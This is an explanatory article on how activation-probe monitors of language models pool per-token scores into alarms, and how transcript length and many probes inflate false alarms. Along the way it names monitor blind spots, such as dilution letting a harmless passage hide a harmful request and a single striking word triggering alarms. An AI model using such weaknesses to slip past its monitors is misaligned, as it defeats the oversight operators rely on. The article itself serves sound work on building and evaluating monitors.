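# Pooling per-token probe scores into decisions on whole responses, and how long transcripts and many probes multiply false alarms

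## From token scores to an alarm

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and estimates whether one property is present, such as a request for help with a cyberattack in a prompt or instructions for making a weapon in a reply. Developers like probes for monitoring because the language model already computes its internal state as it processes text, so running a probe adds only a little arithmetic. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that probes use about a millionth of the computation of medium-sized language models that monitor about equally well.

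Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study the intermediate layers of neural networks. Companies have since used probes in their products. The experiments in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed the misuse probes that Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini, its main language model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran a probe for a month on production traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

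A probe produces a score for every token of a text, often thousands of scores, but the people who operate a monitor need one decision about a whole response, conversation or task.

### Scoring one token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation or hidden state. McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. They used the activations from layer 31, which they picked by cross-validation. The Anthropic probe joins the activations from every layer into one much longer list. An activation depends on the earlier text as well as the token itself, so the same word can have quite different activations in two conversations.

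A linear probe holds one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant. The token score is the weighted sum:

$$s_t = w \cdot h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $w$ is the weight vector and $b$ is the constant. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 1, 0.5 and −2 with a constant of 0.5. The products are 2, −0.5 and −1, which add up to 0.5, and adding the constant gives a token score of 1.0. Many probes then pass the score through a sigmoid, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The sigmoid preserves the order of scores, so a cut-off on the raw score has an exact equivalent on the converted one.

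In training, an optimizer adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples until the scores separate texts with the property from texts without it. The labels usually apply to whole texts. In the Anthropic work, a label covers an exchange, meaning a user's prompt together with the model's reply, and nobody marks which tokens made it harmful. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless paragraph and carry opposite labels because only one of them turns harmful later. Cunningham and colleagues point out that ordinary training pushes the probe towards a prediction of 50% throughout that shared paragraph, and they changed the training loss to avoid this. A token score is therefore rather loose evidence about the text up to that point, because the probe learned from labels that apply to the whole text.

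### Following one response to a decision

Take a short reply to a visitor who has asked the way to the car park: "Use the emergency exit on your left." Count each word and the full stop as one token, which gives eight. A probe for high-stakes situations might assign them these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Use | the | emergency | exit | on | your | left | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
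| −2.0 | −1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Next, a function called the pooling rule turns the token scores of a text into one score. With the mean as the rule, the response score is −0.75. The last step compares that score with a threshold, a number fixed in advance. If the threshold is 0, the response scores below it and raises no alarm. If the operator had chosen the maximum as the pooling rule and kept the same model, probe and threshold, the response score would be 3.0 and the same harmless sentence would raise an alarm.

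A similar case came up when McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on a hand-written question in which someone asked whether it was wrong to have collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors. The probe classified the question as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency". The probe pooled its token scores with learned weights, so a single striking word can change the result even when the pooling rule doesn't take the maximum.

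Depending on the system, an alarm may stop an agent (a language model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls), send the exchange to a slower and better classifier, or call in a human reviewer. A false alarm therefore interrupts the agent's work or wastes computation or the reviewer's time, which limits how low the operator can set the threshold.

### Counting right and wrong alarms

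The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested detected 43% of high-stakes inputs at a threshold where 1% of the low-stakes ones also raised an alarm. Apply those two rates to a made-up stream of 10,000 inputs in which 100 are high-stakes and the other 9,900 are harmless:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 43 | 57 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 142 | 9,858 | 10,000 |

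Three rates come straight out of the table:

- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alarm, 99/9,900, or 1%. Papers often write it as FPR, for false positive rate.
- Recall is the share of high-stakes inputs that raise an alarm, 43/100, or 43%. It also goes by the name of true positive rate, or TPR.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 43/142, or about 30%.

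The false-alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless inputs raise an alarm, not that 1% of alarms are wrong. In this table, seven alarms in ten are wrong because there are so many harmless inputs.

When a behavior is rare, almost all the cases a monitor scores are harmless, so false alarms on even a small share of them can outnumber the real cases. For most alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be lower than the frequency of the behavior.

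Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a harmless question that merely resembles an attack, such as a request to explain a famous data breach, counted less than half as much as a miss. Consistent with these weights, their selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of short, harmless coding prompts and 6.71% of the harmless cybersecurity questions. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on the harmless text used to measure it, and a rate measured on everyday chat is a poor guide to the rate in a deployment with many security engineers.

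AUROC, the most widely quoted measure of a probe, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1.0 means it is perfect. Computing it requires the scores themselves, not just the table, and does not involve choosing a threshold.

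That makes AUROC a poor guide to how an alarm will perform. Suppose ten positive examples all score 5, nine harmless examples score 0, and a tenth harmless example scores 9. Each positive outscores nine of the ten harmless examples, so the AUROC is 0.90, which would look respectable in most papers. But an operator who can tolerate no false alarms on this set has to put the threshold at 9 or above, so a single harmless example reduces recall to zero.

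Measured results show milder versions of the same thing. The probes with 43% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate came from a study that reports a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC and recall at a given false-alarm budget can even move in opposite directions. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) retrained a refusal-predicting probe using an objective that rewarded good ranking only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81% and the false-alarm rate also fell. This shows that the probe with the higher AUROC need not be the better alarm. It isn't enough to recommend the training method, because the run was exploratory and used test data Gao had already inspected, and a variant aimed at a 5% budget made recall much worse.

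The problem is worse when positives are rare. AUROC stays mostly flat as positives become scarcer, according to *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, whereas precision depends heavily on how common they are. That stability is useful for comparing classifiers across datasets, but it also means that AUROC does not show when most alarms will be false. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that the ROC curve itself leads people to an intuitive but wrong reading of the false-alarm rate when the data has few positives. A partial remedy is to measure only the part of the curve an operator could use. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by computing the area over false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

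### A grid of tests

So far there has been one probe and one short reply. Real monitors often face a transcript, the full record of an interaction, which for an agent includes its reasoning, its tool calls and the results the tools return. Operators may also want to watch for several things at once, such as deception, cyberattacks and signs of distress in the user, and train a probe for each. A set of probes that all run on the same text is a probe bank. With n tokens and K probes, the scores form a grid:

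| | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | … | Probe K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | $s_{1,1}$ | $s_{1,2}$ | … | $s_{1,K}$ |
| Token 2 | $s_{2,1}$ | $s_{2,2}$ | … | $s_{2,K}$ |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| Token n | $s_{n,1}$ | $s_{n,2}$ | … | $s_{n,K}$ |

Running 20 probes on a 10,000-token transcript produces 200,000 scores. Each comparison of a score with a threshold is a test that can raise a false alarm on harmless text.

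When a single token or a short run of tokens is enough to raise an alarm, each additional token gives a probe another chance to raise a false one. Monitors that check a reply while the model is still writing it normally work this way, because they have to be able to interrupt at any point. Cunningham and colleagues warn that without smoothing, one token with a spuriously high activation could cause an entire sequence to be flagged. A pooling rule reduces a probe's token scores to one number, and rules differ greatly in how much a long response raises the odds of a high result.

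Each concept the operator adds means another test on every response. GAVEL, a system that Gao cites, combines detectors for separate concepts into configurable safety rules, and designs like this encourage operators to use many probes. If any probe can raise the alarm, a harmless response has twenty chances to trigger a false alarm when there are twenty probes, even after pooling has reduced each probe's token scores to a single score.

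The 200,000 scores are far from independent, however, because neighboring tokens share nearly all of their context and probes for related concepts tend to respond to the same passages. An operator has to measure how much this overlap reduces the number of false alarms.

### One per cent of what?

In the grid, "a 1% false-alarm rate" could mean 1% of the cells, 1% of the pooled scores or 1% of whole transcripts, so the rate is ambiguous unless its unit is stated. The unit is the thing on which one alarm is counted: a token, a turn, a response, a transcript or a task.

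Consider an agent that completes 1,000 harmless tasks a day, each with 20 turns of 500 tokens, under the watch of a single probe. The same 1% then leads to very different days for whoever handles the alarms:

| Unit of the 1% rate | Harmless units per day | Expected false alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Turn | 20,000 | 200 |
| Task | 1,000 | 10 |

Converting one row into another requires more information. Two hundred false alarms on turns might fall in 200 different tasks, affecting 20% of tasks, or in ten tasks that raise an alarm at every turn, affecting only 1%. The false-alarm rate per turn is the same in both cases. Gao states more generally that the rate per row of a dataset does not determine the rate per task, and that more rows of test data will not fix this. The reviewer experiences the any-alarm rate, which is the probability that a harmless unit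 raises at least one alarm among all the scores computed on it.

Published false-alarm rates use different units. McKenzie and colleagues' 1% is per input. The units in Gao's four test settings are an input, a request, a security case made up of ten attempts at the same task, and a template for several browser tasks. A 5% limit per security case covers all ten attempts, so it is much stricter than 5% per attempt.

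The alarm rate also depends on which event counts as an alarm. Over a month of Anthropic's production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Both figures include harmful queries, though these are presumably too few to make much difference. The 5.5% affects the cost of running the larger classifier, while the 0.05% matters to users whose innocent questions might be refused.

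## Mean, maximum and last-token pooling

The simplest pooling rules take the mean of the token scores, the highest token score, or the score at the last token. For a response of $n$ tokens with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the formulas are:

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t \qquad\quad S_{\text{max}} = \max(s_1, \dots, s_n) \qquad\quad S_{\text{last}} = s_n$$

Which pooling rule detects the most depends on how many tokens carry the signal, how strong it is on each of them, and how long the response is. We can quantify this for the mean and the maximum with a simple model in which the scores of harmless tokens are independent draws from a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from their average. In a response with the target behavior, scores follow the same distribution, except that $k$ of the $n$ tokens score $d$ standard deviations higher.

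### Dilution in the mean

Adding $d$ to $k$ of the scores adds $kd$ to their sum and $kd/n$ to their mean. The noise in the mean also shrinks as the response gets longer. The sum of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, so their mean has one of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Detection depends on the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{kd/n}{1/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{kd}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If $k$ and $d$ stay fixed while the response becomes a hundred times longer, the ratio falls to a tenth of its original value. This effect is called dilution, and it happens because the irrelevant tokens add noise to the average but no signal.

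For a false-alarm rate of 1% per response, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations of the noise above zero, so detecting half of the positive responses requires a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.33. To reach that ratio alone, a single token would have to score 33 per-token standard deviations above the ordinary level in a 200-token response, and 329 in a 20,000-token one.

If instead a fixed fraction $f$ of the tokens is elevated, then $k = fn$ and the ratio becomes $fd\sqrt{n}$, which increases with length. The mean therefore works well for properties that run through a whole response, such as an angry tone, but poorly for a single incriminating sentence in a long transcript.

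### How the maximum of noise grows

The probability that one normal score exceeds a high value $x$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$. Among $n$ scores, the expected number above $x$ is then roughly $n e^{-x^2/2}$, and this falls to one at

$$x = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

The formula gives 3.26 for 200 tokens and 4.45 for 20,000. These are a little high, because the exact tail of the normal distribution is thinner than the approximation. The true medians of the highest score are 2.70 and 3.98, respectively. The highest score in harmless text keeps rising with length, though more and more slowly.

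Under maximum pooling, the threshold has to rise with the length of the response. To hold the false-alarm rate at 1% per response, the operator needs a threshold $c$ such that all $n$ scores in a harmless response fall below $c$ with probability 0.99. If $\Phi(c)$ is the probability that one score falls below $c$, then $\Phi(c)^n = 0.99$, which gives a threshold of 3.89 for 200 tokens and 4.89 for 20,000. An operator who kept the 3.89 threshold for 20,000-token responses would get an alarm on 63% of the harmless ones.

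A hundredfold increase in length raises the threshold for the maximum score by one standard deviation. This makes tokens that barely stand out much harder to detect, but has little effect on tokens that score far above the noise.

### One example at two lengths

The table gives the recall of both rules at a false-alarm rate of 1% per response, with a separate threshold for each length.

| Signal | Mean, 200 tokens | Mean, 20,000 tokens | Maximum, 200 tokens | Maximum, 20,000 tokens |
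|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token, 6 deviations higher | 3% | 1% | 98% | 87% |
| 20 tokens, 2 deviations higher | 69% | 2% | 45% | 5% |
| Every token, 0.2 deviations higher | 69% | nearly 100% | 2% | 3% |

In a 200-token response, the 20-token passage raises the mean by 40/200, or 0.2. Noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.071, so the passage raises the mean by 2.83 standard deviations. The threshold is at 2.33, so the monitor misses the passage when noise lowers the mean by more than half a standard deviation, which happens 31% of the time.

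With maximum pooling, the threshold is 3.89. Each of the 20 tokens in the passage scores 2 on average and has a 2.9% chance of crossing the threshold, so the chance that at least one does is about 45%. In the 20,000-token response, the threshold is 4.89 and each token's chance drops to 0.19%. The passage then triggers an alarm about 4% of the time, and noise elsewhere in the response adds roughly one percentage point.

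A monitor with 1% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate does no better than picking responses at random. By that standard, the mean is useless for detecting the single token at either length, and the maximum is nearly useless for detecting the faint signal that covers the whole text. Neither rule detects the 20-token passage in the long response. Averaging over a short rolling window could detect it, because the average of those 20 tokens alone would be almost nine standard deviations above the noise.

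### What the independence assumption hides

In real text, the scores of neighboring tokens are correlated. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the noise comes in runs of ten tokens with identical values, and that the 20-token passage fills exactly two runs. A 200-token response then contains only 20 independent noise values. The noise in the mean roughly triples, and recall with the mean falls from 69% to 8% on this passage. The threshold for the maximum drops to 3.29, which helps, but the passage has only two independent chances to cross it instead of 20, so recall with the maximum falls from 45% to 19%. With the signal unchanged, the maximum is now the better rule for this passage, whereas the mean was better under independent noise.

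Baseline scores also differ between responses. A harmless conversation about surgery may score slightly higher on every token than one about gardening. If these baselines vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the mean score never falls below 0.2, however long the responses are. Recall for the faint signal spread over 20,000 tokens then drops from nearly 100% to 9%.

The maximum has a different problem, which is that harmless tokens can score high more often than the assumption of normal noise predicts. Suppose that one harmless token in 10,000 is a striking word, like "emergency" in the directions to the car park, and scores around 8. About 2% of harmless 200-token responses contain such a word. To keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold must rise to about 8, which cuts recall for the single token at 6 deviations from 98% to 3%. One such word raises the mean by only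 0.04.

The table therefore shows how each rule responds to length, but does not estimate the recall of any real monitor. An operator has to set the threshold using real harmless responses of the length the monitor will score.

### Pooling activations instead of scores

A linear probe gives the same result whether it scores every token and averages the scores, or averages the activations and scores the result once:

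$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (w \cdot h_t + b) = w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t\right) + b$$

This holds because the score is a weighted sum, and the order of adding and weighting makes no difference. In an online summary of their work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues describe their mean probe in the second form, which averages the activations over all token positions and then feeds that one vector to a logistic regression. Because the two forms are equal, an operator who stores one averaged activation per response can later apply any number of linear mean probes to it, including probes for concepts nobody had thought of when the response was written.

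The equality no longer holds if the probe passes each token score through a sigmoid before averaging. For example, two tokens with scores of 8 and −2 have a mean of 3, which the sigmoid converts to 0.95. Applying the sigmoid to each score first gives 0.9997 and 0.12, with a mean of 0.56. The sigmoid limits how much any one token can contribute, so averaging after it dilutes a single extreme score more than averaging the raw scores does.

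The reverse is true of the maximum. Applying a sigmoid before or after taking the maximum score gives the same result, but taking the maximum of the activations, number by number, and then scoring it can give a different one. For example, if two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the probe has weights (1, 1), both tokens score 1, so the maximum score is 1. The number-by-number maximum of the activations is (1, 1), which matches neither token and scores 2.

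Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, measured how much the order matters. They trained detectors for hallucinations (responses that contain factual errors) on three language models and four sets of short questions. Taking the maximum over raw activations did worse than taking the mean in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set. The maximum beat the mean in all twelve when they took it after a small trained layer had turned each token's activation into a set of learned features. For the mean, the order changed AUROC by at most 0.002, even though the two orders are only approximately equivalent for their detector because it isn't fully linear.

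### Which rule does better on real text

McKenzie and colleagues compared the mean, the maximum and the last token with three more elaborate pooling rules for spotting high-stakes conversations. They trained each probe three times with its own pooling rule, using synthetic texts of about 20 to 200 words, and tested the probes on six datasets from other sources. The mean did nearly as well as the best rules, which use weighted averages, and it did best when training data was scarce. The last token did consistently poorly. The maximum also did worse than the mean overall, though it nearly matched the mean on the smallest dataset, which contains conversations between doctors and patients.

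They attribute the result to context rather than length. Whether a conversation is high-stakes usually depends on much of what it contains, so a rule that relies on one token discards evidence. This matches the last row of the worked example, where a faint signal on every token favors the mean. They suspect that the medical conversations were an exception because specific words reveal the stakes there. The study provides little evidence about long agent transcripts, since none of its texts exceeded 4,000 tokens.

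Dilution still occurred in these short texts. One of the hand-written prompts asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona, then for instructions for harassing people on the streets. Embedding a harmful request in a harmless one could lower the probe's score. The probe used learned weights, so even a weighted average can let the harmless part of a text hide the harmful part.

Maximum pooling is more promising for detecting hallucinations, because one false date can make an otherwise accurate answer wrong. Fujikawa and Sato tested this on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, at limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Their detector converts each token's activation into 256 learned features, takes the highest value of each feature across all tokens, and computes a weighted sum of those values. The values can come from different tokens, so this method differs from taking the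 maximum token score, as in the formula above.

| Model | Average answer length (tokens) | AUROC, mean | AUROC, maximum | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 188 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 391 | 0.851 | 0.861 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 237 | 0.669 | 0.750 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 922 | 0.728 | 0.849 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 241 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 983 | 0.742 | 0.788 | 4.6 |

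The maximum did better in all six conditions. Its lead grew with length on the two models whose answers became about four times longer, and shrank slightly on the one whose answers only doubled. That is roughly what dilution would produce, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of length, because Fujikawa and Sato had to change the prompt to get longer answers, and the new prompt also changed how often the models made mistakes. At the longer setting, the training data contained only 69 hallucinated answers from Mistral and 35 from the 70B model. The 70B test set had 75, so a change of 1.8 points in the gap could easily be chance. The two rules also used activations from different layers. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, labeled the answers, and it judged the long ones from its own knowledge, without a reference.

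The result also may not carry over to the maximum of token scores. The study included an earlier detector, HaMI, which scores each token and averages the highest tenth of the scores. HaMI scored 0.783 on the long answers from the 70B model, almost the same as the per-feature maximum. It scored only 0.716 on the long answers from Mistral, slightly below the mean, although the per-feature maximum had its largest lead there. That lead may come from combining features from different tokens, which a single score per token doesn't allow.

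Fujikawa and Sato also tested a detector cut down to one feature. This is closer to the simple rule, because taking the maximum then picks out one extreme token. On short trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the maximum scored 0.833 and the mean 0.770. This result supports using the maximum for localized errors, but the answers averaged fewer than ten tokens, so it doesn't show how length affects the comparison.

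Dilution also affects training. An optimizer changes the probe's weights in proportion to the gradient, which measures how much each weight influences the response score. In a 200-token response, the mean divides each token's contribution to that gradient by 200. Fujikawa and Sato prove that if only $s$ of the $T$ tokens activate the relevant features, the squared gradient is larger under the maximum than under the mean by a factor of the order of $(T/s)^2$. For one token in 200, that is 40,000, up to a constant factor. Besides having trouble detecting short signals in long texts, a mean-pooled probe may therefore learn little from them during training. The proof covers one response at a time, and Fujikawa and Sato note that it does not show that a detector trained on many responses would learn faster with the maximum.

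### Reading only the last token

The noise model does not suit last-token pooling because it treats tokens as independent, and if they were, the last token would reveal nothing about the others. Attention, which combines information from different positions in a language model, allows the last activation to summarize the whole response. The probe scores only that activation, so each response gets one score whatever its length, and there is no growing maximum to correct for.

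Last-token pooling can miss something alarming that happened 5,000 tokens earlier, because the model computes its last activation to predict the next token, and that activation may contain little information about earlier events that don't help with the prediction. A monitor that reads only the last token also can't interrupt a response halfway through.

Results for last-token probes vary widely with the text. On the long factual answers, a last-token probe did worse than both the mean and the maximum on all three models, and at the 1,024-token limit it trailed the maximum by 7 to 18 points. On the short questions, it did worse than the mean with the two smaller models but better on all four question sets with the 70B model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that last-token reading reached AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.983 on single answers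 and on reviews cut to 120 words. It seems to work best when the text is short and the last token completes what the probe is judging.

### Training at one position and scoring at all of them

An operator with a good last-token probe might run it on every token and keep the highest score, to catch problems as they appear. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with probe directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment, which they computed from last-token activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Using the same directions both times, they scored held-out texts once at the last token and once by taking the maximum score over all tokens.

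| Concept | Model | AUROC, last token | Change when keeping the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054 |

All six losses remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The likely cause is that activations in the middle of a text have a different average and spread from those at the end. Suppose a probe scores the last token 1 on average in true answers and −1 in false ones, but scores commas about 3 in both. The probe works well at the last token. With maximum pooling, nearly every answer with a comma scores about 3, whether it is true or false.

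This is evidence against applying a probe to token positions it wasn't trained on, not against maximum pooling in general. Sadeghi and Becker did not fit a direction on all token positions, which might have recovered some or all of the lost performance. A mismatch between training and scoring can't explain the weak results for maximum pooling in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison, because they trained those probes with the same pooling rule they used for scoring.

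Mean pooling performed much better, though for this test Sadeghi and Becker recomputed the directions from averaged activations. AUROC fell by 0.007 to 0.016 on truthfulness and rose by 0.006 to 0.015 on sentiment, though the rise was not statistically significant after the correction. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm on sentiment because a reviewer's opinion is spread over the whole review. These results are a reason to choose the pooling rule before training the probe, and to retrain the probe if the rule changes.

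### Appending a question

One variant of last-token pooling makes the final position more informative by adding a fixed question, such as "Did the assistant deceive the user?", to a copy of the finished transcript. The monitor runs the language model over the added tokens, and the probe reads the activation at the last one. To process the question, the model has to gather the relevant information from the transcript, so that information is more likely to be present at this position than at the end of an ordinary reply. The position also has the same role in every transcript, so the probe always scores the kind of token it was trained on, rather than a comma or a token in the middle of a code block.

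Here too, the number of noise scores doesn't grow with length, because each transcript yields one score. But repeating the question after every turn of a 20-turn task produces 20 scores, each of which could cause a false alarm.

Adding a question to the end of a transcript takes far less computation than processing the transcript with the language model, but far more than running a probe. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.3-70B needs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, while a mean probe on its activations needs 8,192. A 15-token question after a 20,000-token transcript takes less than a thousandth of the computation used to process the transcript, if the operator has kept the model's intermediate results. That is still more than 10,000 times the computation needed to run a mean probe over every token. Each concept also needs its own question and pass through the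 model, whereas ordinary probes can all use the same activations.

A monitor can also skip the probe and use the model's answer to the question as its verdict. McKenzie and colleagues mention a version of this as a way to reduce the compute needed for their most accurate monitor, which was the same Llama model prompted to classify the conversation. That monitor had to process the whole conversation again because the prompt changed the format. Keeping the original format and putting the question at the end would avoid most of this repeated computation, though they say it is unclear how accuracy would change. The same uncertainty applies to a probe on the question, because its score depends on how well the model can judge its own transcript when asked.

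## Rolling windows, moving averages and learned weights

With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, neither the mean nor the maximum score could detect a 20-token passage in a 20,000-token response. Researchers have proposed several intermediate rules that average scores over a few neighboring tokens or weight some tokens more than others.

### The highest rolling mean

A rolling mean averages the scores in a window of $M$ consecutive tokens, then moves the window along by one token and averages again. The response score is the highest of these averages:

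$$S_{\text{roll}} = \max_t \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} s_{t-j}$$

With a window of four tokens, the first average for the directions to the car park ("Use the emergency exit on your left.") is (−2.0 − 1.5 + 3.0 + 1.0)/4, or 0.125. Moving the window one token drops "Use" and adds "on", which raises the average to 0.25, and the next step raises it to 0.375. The last two windows have negative averages, so the response score, which is the highest window average, is 0.375. The mean of all the token scores is −0.75, and their maximum is 3.0.

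In the noise model, averaging 20 independent scores shrinks the standard deviation of the noise to $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22. If the 20 tokens of the passage are adjacent, one window covers them exactly, and its average rises by 2, which is 8.9 standard deviations of the window's noise.

Using windows also lowers the threshold. A 200-token response has 181 windows, but neighboring windows share 19 of their 20 tokens, so the highest average behaves like the maximum of fewer independent draws. A standard approximation for moving averages of normal noise puts the threshold for 1% false alarms at about 3.6 standard deviations for 200 tokens and 4.75 for 20,000, compared with 3.89 and 4.89 for the maximum of single scores.

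The table compares the window's approximate recall with that of the mean or the maximum, whichever did better.

| Signal | Mean or maximum, 200 tokens | Window, 200 tokens | Mean or maximum, 20,000 tokens | Window, 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token, 6 deviations higher | 98% | 7% | 87% | 1% |
| 20 adjacent tokens, 2 deviations higher | 69% | nearly 100% | 5% | nearly 100% |
| Every token, 0.2 deviations higher | 69% | 15% | nearly 100% | 37% |

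The window detects the passage almost every time at both lengths, but it usually misses the single token. A score of 6 on one token raises the 20-token average by only 0.3, or 1.3 standard deviations of the average's noise.

### Matching the window to the signal

For a passage of $k$ adjacent tokens, each $d$ deviations higher, the best-placed window of $M$ tokens has a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\frac{d \cdot \min(k, M)}{\sqrt{M}}$$

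The ratio is highest when the window length $M$ equals the passage length $k$, because a shorter window leaves out some of the evidence and a longer one adds noise. For the 20-token passage, the ratio is 8.9 with a window of 20 and 4.5 with a window of either 5 or 80, so a window four times too short or too long halves the ratio. In a 20,000-token response, a ratio of 4.5 is roughly at the threshold, which is about 4.9 for the 5-token window and 4.5 for the 80-token window.

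The window also has to move one token at a time. If the monitor instead cut the response into fixed blocks of 20 tokens, a passage could fall half in one block and half in the next, and its ratio would drop from 8.9 to 4.5.

Correlated noise shrinks the benefit of any window. Suppose again that noise comes in runs of ten identical values and that the passage fills two runs. A 20-token window then averages two independent values instead of 20. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the passage stands only 2.8 standard deviations above the noise. Recall falls from nearly 100% to about 35% at 200 tokens and about 7% at 20,000. The window still does better than the mean and the maximum, which detected 8% and 19% of these passages at 200 tokens.

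An operator can estimate the size of this effect by comparing the spread of window averages with the spread of single scores on harmless text. Averaging over a window of 20 would cut the standard deviation to 22% of that of single scores if the noise were independent, but in the example with runs of ten it falls only to 71%. Dividing the standard deviation of single scores by that of window averages and squaring the result gives the effective number of independent values in a window, which here is $(1/0.71)^2$, or about two.

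### Exponential moving averages

A monitor that computes rolling means has to store the last $M$ scores. An exponential moving average needs only its own previous value:

$$E_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}, \qquad S_{\text{EMA}} = \max_t E_t$$

The smoothing constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the newest token. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights from the newest token backwards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. On the car-park sentence, the average starts at zero, then falls to −1.0 after "Use" and −1.25 after "the". "Emergency" raises it to 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × (−1.25), or 0.875, and "exit" raises it to its highest value, 0.94.

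The noise in this average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ that is 0.58, the same as for a plain average of three tokens. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 0.23, the same as for an average of 19. The table gives the strength of both short signals and the thresholds they have to cross, in standard deviations of each rule's noise.

| Rule | Single token | 20-token passage | Threshold, 200 tokens | Threshold, 20,000 tokens |
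|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Moving average, α = 0.1 | 2.6 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Rolling mean of 20 | 1.3 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

A constant of 0.5 therefore smooths very lightly. It keeps most of the single-token signal and moderately strengthens the passage.

Cunningham and colleagues introduced this rule for probes in their 2025 work on cost-effective classifiers, to counter dilution in long inputs. They trained an ordinary mean probe on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. To score a new prompt, they passed each token score through a sigmoid, applied a moving average with a constant of 0.5, and took the highest value. They chose 0.5 because it had worked best in preliminary experiments.

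When scored with the mean, the probe performed worse than a separate classifier using about 0.6% of the main model's computation. With the moving average, its performance fell between those of classifiers using 2% and 9%. Training was the same in both cases, so the change in scoring caused the improvement. Changing the scoring rule after training hurt the last-token probes that Sadeghi and Becker tested, but a mean probe learns from every position in the text.

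The same method raised many false alarms when Kramár and colleagues tried it on multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. The moving average missed 5% of the malicious conversations, against 63% for the mean, but it also flagged 75% of the harmless ones, against 8%. They had chosen both thresholds on short prompts, so the comparison reflects both the quality of the rule and a threshold that didn't carry over to longer conversations.

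### Weights that depend on the scores

Softmax pooling averages over the whole response but gives high-scoring tokens more weight:

$$S_{\text{soft}} = \sum_t w_t s_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\phi}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\phi}}$$

The temperature $\phi$ controls how much more weight the higher-scoring tokens get. At a temperature of 1, "emergency" gets 84% of the weight in the car-park sentence, and the response scores 2.54. At a temperature of 5, the word gets 25%, and the response scores −0.05. At very high temperatures, the response's score is close to the mean of its token scores, and at very low ones it is close to the maximum.

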